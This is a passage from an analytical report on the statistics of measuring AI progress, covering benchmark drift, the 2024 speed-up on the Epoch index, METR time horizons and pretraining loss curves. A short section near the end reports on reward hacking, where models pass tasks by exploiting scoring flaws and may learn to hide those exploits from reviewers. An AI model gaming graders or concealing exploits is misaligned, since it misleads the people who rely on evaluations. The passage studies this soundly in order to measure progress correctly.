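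Linking assumes that both versions measure the same ability and that the line drawn from the linking models also holds for better models. It also assumes that the old version was still reliable when the linking models were tested on it. This is the most doubtful assumption, since operators usually replace tests because they have become unreliable. If leaked answers raised both linking models' old scores by 3 points but didn't affect their new ones, every later model's converted score would be 3 points too high. Earlier models' scores would not be inflated, so the 3 points would be mistaken for progress.

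Errors also build up along a chain. Getting from the first version to the fifth takes four links. Independent random errors of 1 point in each link combine to a total error of 2 points, while biases of 1 point in the same direction add up to 4.

### What a data model could do

For a single benchmark, a data model could include both a ceiling and a bias that changes with time:

> expected score = *c* × σ(*α*(*C* − *D*) + *δt*)

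Here *δ* is the drift per year and *t* is the time since the benchmark's release. As in the example with two testers, the analyst can separate drift from growth in capability only if they can assume that some other benchmark doesn't drift.

The most useful extra data would be scores on a private set of new problems of the same type that developers have never seen. The two sets needn't be equally difficult, because only the change in the gap between their scores from one model to another matters. But the private set has to be fairly large. With 500 public and 200 private problems and scores around 80%, that change has a standard error of up to 4.7 percentage points, so comparing a single pair of models would reveal only a big leak. A private set also can't detect training for the type of task, which helps equally on both sets. To detect that, an analyst would have to give all models the same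 extra training, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did, and outsiders can't easily do this with models whose weights are secret.

An analyst should estimate the ceiling from an audit rather than from the scores, because a low ceiling and a gentle slope predict much the same scores until progress stalls. Auditing the problems that models fail is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but finding lenient tests requires checking the passes too, as METR's maintainers did. A random sample of problems would cover both. If 16% of problems are faulty, a sample of 100 estimates their share with a standard error of 3.7 points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 340 problems, which is most of SWE-bench Verified. The analyst would still need to know how often models pass the faulty problems, and to let that rate differ between older and newer models.

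The simplest option is to retire the benchmark, keeping only its scores from before a cut-off date. This requires a successor benchmark and enough models tested on both that date from before the old one became unreliable. It also requires a rule for choosing the cut-off date that doesn't depend on the resulting trend. If the ceiling is taken to be 100%, dropping the SWE-bench Verified scores from after August 2025 removes the slowdown from the series, and an analyst who expected steady progress could easily take that as a reason to drop them.

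## Did progress speed up in 2024?

The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified depends on assumptions about one benchmark. On scales that combine many benchmarks, the frontier has instead risen almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as it did before.

Ho and colleagues tested for a speed-up by fitting a line whose slope could change once to the capability scores of frontier models. In the best fit, the slope changes in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just below their threshold of 2 for calling the change an acceleration.

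Epoch AI later fitted the same kind of line to the Epoch Capabilities Index, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and estimated a break on 8 April 2024. The rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. The evidence for a break is fairly good, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the scores are 5.7 times as probable under the broken line as under a straight one. The size and date of the break are much less certain. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

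### The models of 2026

The faster rate has persisted. The table compares the 2026 records with Epoch AI's two trend lines, which rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for earlier models. It extends the line for earlier models beyond the last of them, GPT-4.5.

| Model | Release | ECI | Reasoning line | Older line, extended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | 141.6 |
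| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | 142.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 142.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 143.7 |

Epoch AI fitted the reasoning line to these models, so their close match with it isn't a successful forecast. But by June the frontier was almost 19 points above the older line, far more than the error in any single score could explain.

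The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. This gap matters less than it seems, because a fitted line that can change slope but can't jump has to steepen early to reach a higher level. On 12 September 2024, the older line is at 132.6 and the reasoning line is at 137.3, so the change looks like a jump of almost 5 points followed by a steeper climb. The reasoning line, if extended backwards, meets the older one in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out.

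### False alarms

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated histories of AI in which they knew the true growth rate. In a typical history, 600 models and 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty appear over ten years. Capability rises at a constant rate until a chosen date and then 2, 4 or 8 times as fast. Each model gets scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers check whether the method can detect the acceleration from these scores.

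With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. It detected larger accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

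Ho and colleagues then ran the method on histories without any acceleration. It falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This is probably partly because the fit can place the break at any point, including just before a run of models that happened to be strong. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not to prove them.

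With so many false alarms, one detected break is weak evidence. Bayes' rule gives its weight:

> odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm if there was a break) / P(alarm if there was none)

If we assume that the method catches 95% of real accelerations, and use the average false-alarm rate of 0.38, a detection multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by 0.95 / 0.38 = 2.5. This would raise a prior probability of 50% to 71%, and one of 20% to 38%, so someone who started at 20% would still think there was probably no acceleration.

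| False-alarm rate | Factor | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 6.8 | 87% | 63% |
| 38% | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 54% | 1.8 | 64% | 31% |

Even this update may be too large. An unbiased estimate of a true doubling comes out below 2 about half the time, so a threshold of 2, applied once, would miss about half of all real doublings. The Bayes factor would then be 0.5 / 0.38 = 1.3, which raises a prior probability of 50% only to 57%. Epoch AI's Bayes factor of 5.7 would raise it to 85%, but that figure treats the record scores as independent points around a line, and they aren't quite independent because each record has to beat the one before.

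The synthetic tests also assume that the noise is constant in size and unrelated to the acceleration. The noise in the real data has changed. The 90% interval is 9 points wide for GPT-4 and 3 points wide for OpenAI's o3 from 2025, although o3's interval is narrow partly because the model scores close to GPT-5, whose value is fixed.

The second assumption matters more. None of the invented histories contains a bias that starts to grow at the date of the break. Such a bias would produce the same scores as a real acceleration, so the method would report an acceleration in either case. The 38% therefore covers only breaks that arise by chance, and we can't tell from these tests how often a change in measurement would look like an acceleration.

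### Reasons to think the speed-up is real

The break has a plausible cause. Reasoning models were a new kind of system, and every model that set a record after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was one. A straight line fitted to the frontier up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year. (Ho and colleagues chose that date on purpose, as the worst moment to make such a forecast.)

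In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. Two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions for the index, time horizons and a separate mathematics index. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data support a speed-up more firmly than a sudden break.

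Time horizons show a similar change. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the doubling time for time horizons may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 index points correspond to one doubling, so the index's rates before and after the break imply doubling times of 7.2 and 3.9 months, close to those figures. Some of this agreement is built in, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the two measures on the same models. Epoch AI's own analysis of time horizons found a speed-up of only 40%, in October 2024. Both measures show that progress sped up, but they match less well on when and by how much.

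More frequent releases don't explain the change either. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, whereas the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with each model leading for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. Frequent small records can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with values interpolated for every day between records, and again using only the main numbered releases of three companies. Its conclusions still held.

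Closer competition also strengthens the winner's curse, but in the worked example, going from one leader to five equally good ones over two years added only 1.2 points a year, much less than the break of about 7 points a year.

The best evidence that the speed-up isn't purely an artefact may be that progress also sped up among models without step-by-step reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, the highest score among these models rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Time horizons also grew quickly before there were any reasoning models, from 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten weeks later, according to Epoch AI's dataset. These comparisons use few models, and it's easy to pick dates that make the difference look large, so they are suggestive at most.

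The slow start is also uncertain. The Decoder calls GPT-4 a genuine outlier at its launch, and a trend line that starts at a high outlier is too flat. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its 90% interval, growth up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been 7.3 points a year instead of 3, and much of the contrast would disappear. Epoch AI's longer series is less affected by this problem because it starts more than a year before GPT-4. It still shows a ratio of 1.85, but its earliest models have very few scores.

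### More computation per question

The conditions of measurement also changed when reasoning models appeared. Developers and testers can let these models reason for longer by using more computing power, and the amounts have become very large. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, and produced almost four times as much text as the median competitor.

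A score doesn't show how much computation went into it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score with about a third of the output. A trend in the best scores, regardless of computation used, therefore reflects both better models and more computation per question.

One reply is that earlier models couldn't have used the extra time. Developers had to train models to reason at length, and a model that can use an hour of computation to reach a correct answer has an ability GPT-4 lacked. More spending also doesn't guarantee a higher score. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the run with OpenAI's scaffold scored far higher than the run with the standard scaffold and cost less ($19,000 versus $26,000).

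If capability means the best a model can do with any amount of computation, the gain from extra computation is real progress. Under a definition that fixes the amount of computation per question, part of the gain is a change in measurement conditions. An analyst can use either definition, but combining low-computation scores from before 2024 with high-computation scores from after it will produce a break in the trend, even if scores measured consistently at either level show none.

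A single increase in the budget would cause a jump, not a steeper slope. To keep the slope steep, the budget has to keep growing:

> extra points a year = points per tenfold increase × tenfold increases a year

Suppose, using an invented figure, that each tenfold increase in computation per question adds 4 index points. Computation per question would then have to grow a hundredfold every year to explain the whole 8-point difference between 6 and 14 points a year. Growth that fast would be hard to sustain for long, so computation per question can more easily explain the jump in late 2024 than all of the faster rise since then.

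### Training for tasks that a program can mark

The second possible source of bias is training. Around the same time, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. This is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks for the same reason.

Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in these two fields, and that progress may have been less general than it appears from the headline numbers. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no speedup, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on working under such limits. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real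 break in the trend.

Uneven progress across skills can create a break in the trend even if no skill speeds up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mathematics and programming improve by 14 points a year throughout and everything else by 6. An index that gives mathematics and programming a weight of 20% rises by 7.6 points a year. If new benchmarks increase that weight to 80%, the index rises by 12.4 points a year. The apparent speed-up of 63% comes entirely from the change in the mix of tests. The real mix has also changed, because benchmark designers write new tests to distinguish between current models, and since 2024 those have been reasoning models.

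Ho and colleagues' check, which drops benchmarks at random, doesn't rule this out, because a random subset usually has about the same mix of old and new benchmarks as the full set.

The mix of tasks seems to matter. Anthropic's in-house version of the index and Epoch AI's differ on recent models. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's. According to Globaia, METR used Anthropic's version for the benchmark trend in its assessment that progress at Anthropic had about doubled by October 2026.

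### Why agreement between the measures proves less than it seems

A break in all three measures is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it would be if their errors were unrelated. The measures rate many of the same models, so training or extra computation that improves a model's results on checkable tasks can raise all three. The mathematics index also shares its main benchmarks, including FrontierMath, with the Epoch index. Time horizons come from other tasks, but these are mostly software tasks.

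Long tasks can also exaggerate a steady improvement. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Both benchmarks and time horizons have moved from short tasks to long ones, so the same gain in reliability may look larger later in each series.

A second calculation shows how much an analyst can infer from agreement. Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 40% for a real speed-up, 20% for a change in measurement and 40% for a steady trend. A speed-up or a change in measurement triggers an alarm 95% of the time, and a steady trend triggers one 38% of the time.

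| Explanation | Before | After one alarm | After a second alarm with independent noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real speed-up | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| Change in measurement | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| Steady trend | 40% | 21% | 10% |

The second alarm makes a steady trend unlikely, but a real speed-up is still exactly twice as probable as a change in measurement. More measures of the same kind would not change that ratio, because the alarms are equally likely under either explanation.

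For measurement bias to account for the whole break in the trend, it would have to grow by about 7 index points a year from April 2024, which adds up to 12 points by the end of 2025. That is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Changes in measurement could well explain a few of those points, most likely in the late 2024 jump. Explaining all 12 would take several large biases growing together, so a real speed-up, smaller than the measured one, seems more likely than none.

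### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to rerun old and new models with the same prompts, tools and amount of computation per question, then repeat the test with more computation. If the trend steepens in 2024 even with the smaller amount, extra computation can't explain it. If it steepens only with the larger amount, models have become better at using computation, and whether that counts as progress depends on how progress is defined.

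Such a test wouldn't need many models. With ten models spread evenly over the 18 months on each side of the break, and a standard deviation of 1.5 points around each trend line, the difference between the two slopes would have a standard error of about 1.5 points a year. That is small enough to detect a change of 7 points a year easily, and probably to distinguish it from a change half as large. The benchmarks would need a very wide range of difficulty, because otherwise the old models would score near 0% and the new ones near 100%.

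The old models are harder to get, because companies withdraw them. Anyone can still run models with downloadable weights, but these are a poor substitute for early frontier models. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-70B was more than 12 points behind GPT-4 when it came out in July 2023, while Llama 3.1-405B was only 1 point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later. A trend based on downloadable models would therefore combine progress at the frontier with their catching up to it.

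New tasks that developers have never seen would test the effect of training, particularly if people had to judge the results. If progress on these tasks also sped up in 2024, training for checkable tasks could not be the whole explanation. Hong's test on real work at Epoch AI comes close to this. None of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But all six were recent, so measuring a growth rate would require giving the same work to models from 2023 and 2024.

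A third option is a measure that doesn't use benchmarks, such as how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Computation per question and training on checkable tasks can't distort it, since both come afterwards. For the same reason, it would miss any real progress from teaching models to reason, so a steady curve through 2024 would be compatible with both explanations.

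## METR's time horizons: measurement near the limit of the tasks

METR's time horizons, which also seem to have grown faster since 2024, avoid many of the problems of combined benchmark data. METR chooses the tasks, runs the AI models itself and keeps the result of every attempt, so differences between testers can't distort the trend. Most of the remaining error comes from the tasks, and it grows as AI models come close to completing the hardest ones.

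### From task results to a doubling time

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results become a time horizon:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's human time. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate instead.
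2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI model's chance of success from the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.
4. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is

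> chance of success = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the AI model's horizon and *β* is the slope. This is the S-curve that Epoch AI fits to whole benchmarks, with the logarithm of the human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The horizon is measured in minutes or hours, which are easier to interpret than index points.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person. The AI model is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

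### Three versions of the trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and the frontier horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of 53 others. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the old and new estimates:

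| AI model | Release | Old suite | New suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The old estimates imply a doubling time of 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the new ones imply 4.9 months, although the AI models are the same. In METR's own fits, the new estimates shorten the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. An entirely new set of tasks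 could have changed the estimated trend more.

METR also switched the software it used to run the tests, but this affected the results much less. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. So even a single tester with a nearly constant setup can get a different growth rate by changing the tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest figures in METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public AI models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

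The 27-hour figure doesn't continue the series from the previous suite, on which Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Going from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would mean a doubling time of almost eight months, while doubling every 3.6 months would have taken the frontier to about 68 hours. Either the old suite overstated Opus 4.6's horizon, or the new tasks are harder for AI relative to the time they take people, or both.

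Doubling times from different reports aren't comparable either. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is shorter than January's figure for the period since 2023 but longer than its figure for the period since 2024. Someone could argue that progress had sped up or slowed down, depending on which January figure they used.

### Why the error grows at the frontier

The table gives METR's 95% confidence intervals on the suite of January 2026. The last column divides the upper limit by the estimate.

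| AI model | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit / estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

The interval for GPT-4 spans about two doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half, which is over a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

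The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Doubling the number of long tasks in January lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5 and solved most of the long tasks too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. If an AI model solved every task, the results would put a lower limit on its horizon but no upper limit.

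Repeating the same tasks helps little. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an AI model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

To see how this affects the horizon, suppose an AI model solves half of 31 long tasks and gets the same result every time it repeats one. The success rate then has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Near the 50% point, an error in the success rate translates into

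> error in ln *h* = error in success rate / (*β* × 0.25)

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, so the slope of its success curve is about 0.6. At that slope, an error of 9 points in the success rate changes the horizon by a factor of 1.8, and the factor would be larger if the curve were shallower.

Very easy tasks also affect the slope, so doing better on them can lower the estimated horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

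A few unusual tasks can also have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon. Without the tasks whose statements and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a handful of optimisation tasks, a type of work Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

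Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's analysis made growth look too fast. Its fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Correcting the mistake reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. Its effect on the trend was the same as that of a tester whose bias grows over time.

### If the latest horizons are wrong by a factor of two

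An error of a factor of two in a time horizon equals one doubling. It changes the estimated doubling time if it affects only the latest horizons, but not if it affects all of them equally.

Suppose the measured time horizons of eight AI models, released at equal intervals, give a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table shows the true doubling time, in months, if the latest measurements are off by a factor of two.

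| Length of the series | Wrong measurements | Measured at twice the true horizon | Measured at half the true horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | Last one | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Two years | Last three | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| One year | Last one | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| One year | Last three | 5.8 | 2.6 |

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. At 5.8 months it grows about fourfold, and at 2.6 months more than twentyfold. One bad measurement has fairly little effect on a series of two years or more, but it can undermine a claim that progress has changed within the past year.

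The rows with three errors are realistic because recent AI models all take the same few long tasks. If several of those tasks are easier than their human times suggest, all the recent horizons will be too long. METR calculates each AI model's interval separately, by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts. The intervals therefore don't measure the correlation between different models' errors, which an analyst needs to calculate the uncertainty of the slope.

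### How long does a task take a person?

METR fits its curve as if the human times were exact, although they are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual successful attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but for 29% of all tasks the human time is an expert's estimate, not an average of measured times. METR had human measurements for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It expects 80% of the estimated lengths to be within a factor of four of the true length.

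Measuring more long tasks would be expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail their tasks.

Noise in the estimates of how long tasks take humans biases the time horizons of the best AI models upwards. In a suite with few very long tasks, a task estimated at 20 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 10-hour task than an underestimated 40-hour one. The tasks with the longest estimates are therefore shorter, on average, than estimated, so AI models that solve them get credit for more hours than they should.

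METR tried to correct for noise in the human times using SIMEX. It added extra noise to those times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but it is very uncertain, since METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the bias appears mainly at the recent end of the trend.

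The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. If all AI models share one slope, Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes before the correction, which removes only another half-hour. The shared slope also best predicted results on tasks that METR had left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer it and to think that 12 hours was too high.

Even a large correction to one AI model's horizon changes the trend only slightly. In the two-year example above, reducing the last horizon by 36% lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 3.8. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, included the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. This made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the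 analysis.

ErnestScribbler also accounted for failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful ones, which leaves out people who might have needed much longer. Including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's noise correction lowers them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower all horizons by a factor of 2.3. The level of the horizons is therefore much less certain than their rate of growth.

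The measured growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks. Suppose the people who did the ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the ten-minute tasks. The horizons of recent AI models would then be too short by a factor of two relative to those of older models, and true progress would have been faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for more.

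### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Their model gave each task its own difficulty, used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time, and allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated attempts. It predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's straight-line model on all twelve measures they calculated, though some gains were small.

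Task difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI model that can do 3-minute tasks can nearly do 30-minute ones, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A chart of exact horizons would therefore have shown a burst of growth in those years even if ability had risen steadily.

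The published trend seems to have avoided most of this distortion, partly by luck. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched the horizons from the straight-line fit, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. The straight line uses results from tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in the middle barely affects it. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR's fit can't have imposed that growth because, like Epoch AI's, it doesn't use release dates.

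Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with length in the same way for tasks much longer than 30 hours. If it levels off again, small improvements in AI will produce enormous gains in the time horizon. One reason to expect this levelling off, according to Cotra, is that a month-long software project is usually a collection of smaller pieces, while a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people. An AI model that can reliably finish each piece and keep track of the whole might manage projects of almost any length.

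METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. It is harder to decide whether a large software project is one long task or many short ones. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team would need. This might be a better guide to difficulty, but it would require a new data series, and timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

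### Attempts that exploit the scoring

An AI model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such attempts with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several human reviewers then check the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit.

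With a slope of 0.6, if 5% of attempts at tasks near an AI model's horizon succeed only through undetected exploits of the scoring, the measured horizon will be 40% too long. If newer AI models become better at hiding their exploits, the undetected share will rise and progress will look faster than it is. Marking every exploit as a failure can make the measured horizon too short, because some AI models could have solved the task legitimately if the shortcut had not been there.

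AI models may also perform differently depending on how a task is framed, which would violate the assumption that a test doesn't affect what it measures.

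## Pretraining loss and in-house indexes as steadier measures

AI benchmarks saturate, leak or change within a couple of years, so they don't provide a lasting reference for correcting other measurements. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published two kinds of series that might do better. Both companies disclosed pretraining loss for models going back years, and Anthropic also published its in-house version of the Epoch index. In each series, a single tester measures every generation of a company's models, including some that nobody outside the company has used.

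### How loss is calculated

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, turns this raw model into an assistant that can solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the raw model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better:

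> loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose these probabilities were 50%, 25% and 80% for three tokens. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to this power, or 2.15, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. This "log-perplexity" is the same as the loss.

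Measuring pretraining loss avoids many of the errors in benchmark scores because it needs no scaffold, effort setting or grader. Every token contributes to the result, so even a moderate amount of text gives many observations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

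Loss has no obvious ceiling, but it has a floor, because nobody can predict every next word. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki counts the unknown floor among the proposal's difficulties. The floor affects how much progress a given fall in loss represents. If the floor on OpenAI's test text were 0.6, a fall of 0.03 would remove about 10% of the avoidable loss for a model at 0.91, but 19% for one at 0.76. Equal steps in loss are no more certain than equal steps on the Epoch index to be equal steps in ability.

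### The two curves

OpenAI's curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss then barely changed for almost three years. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Cunningham, fitted a line that falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

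Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. The table gives some of the values, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Date | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
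| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Best released model (Claude Fable 5.2) | by November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't mean it predicts text three times as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. A change of unit multiplies every value on a curve by the same number, so percentage changes stay the same. A change of text does affect them, because source code and prose have different minimum losses, so even percentage changes are only roughly comparable.

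Both curves get steeper in 2026, but for Anthropic the size of the change depends on which models one counts. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year if the series ends with the internal model, which is about 2.4 times as fast. If the series ends with the best released model, the rate was 0.022, which is hardly any faster. The 0.043 figure mixes two kinds of date, since the earlier models are plotted at their release dates and the internal model is plotted before its release. METR avoided this problem with OpenAI's data by leaving the unreleased model out of its fit.

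### Equal loss, unequal capability

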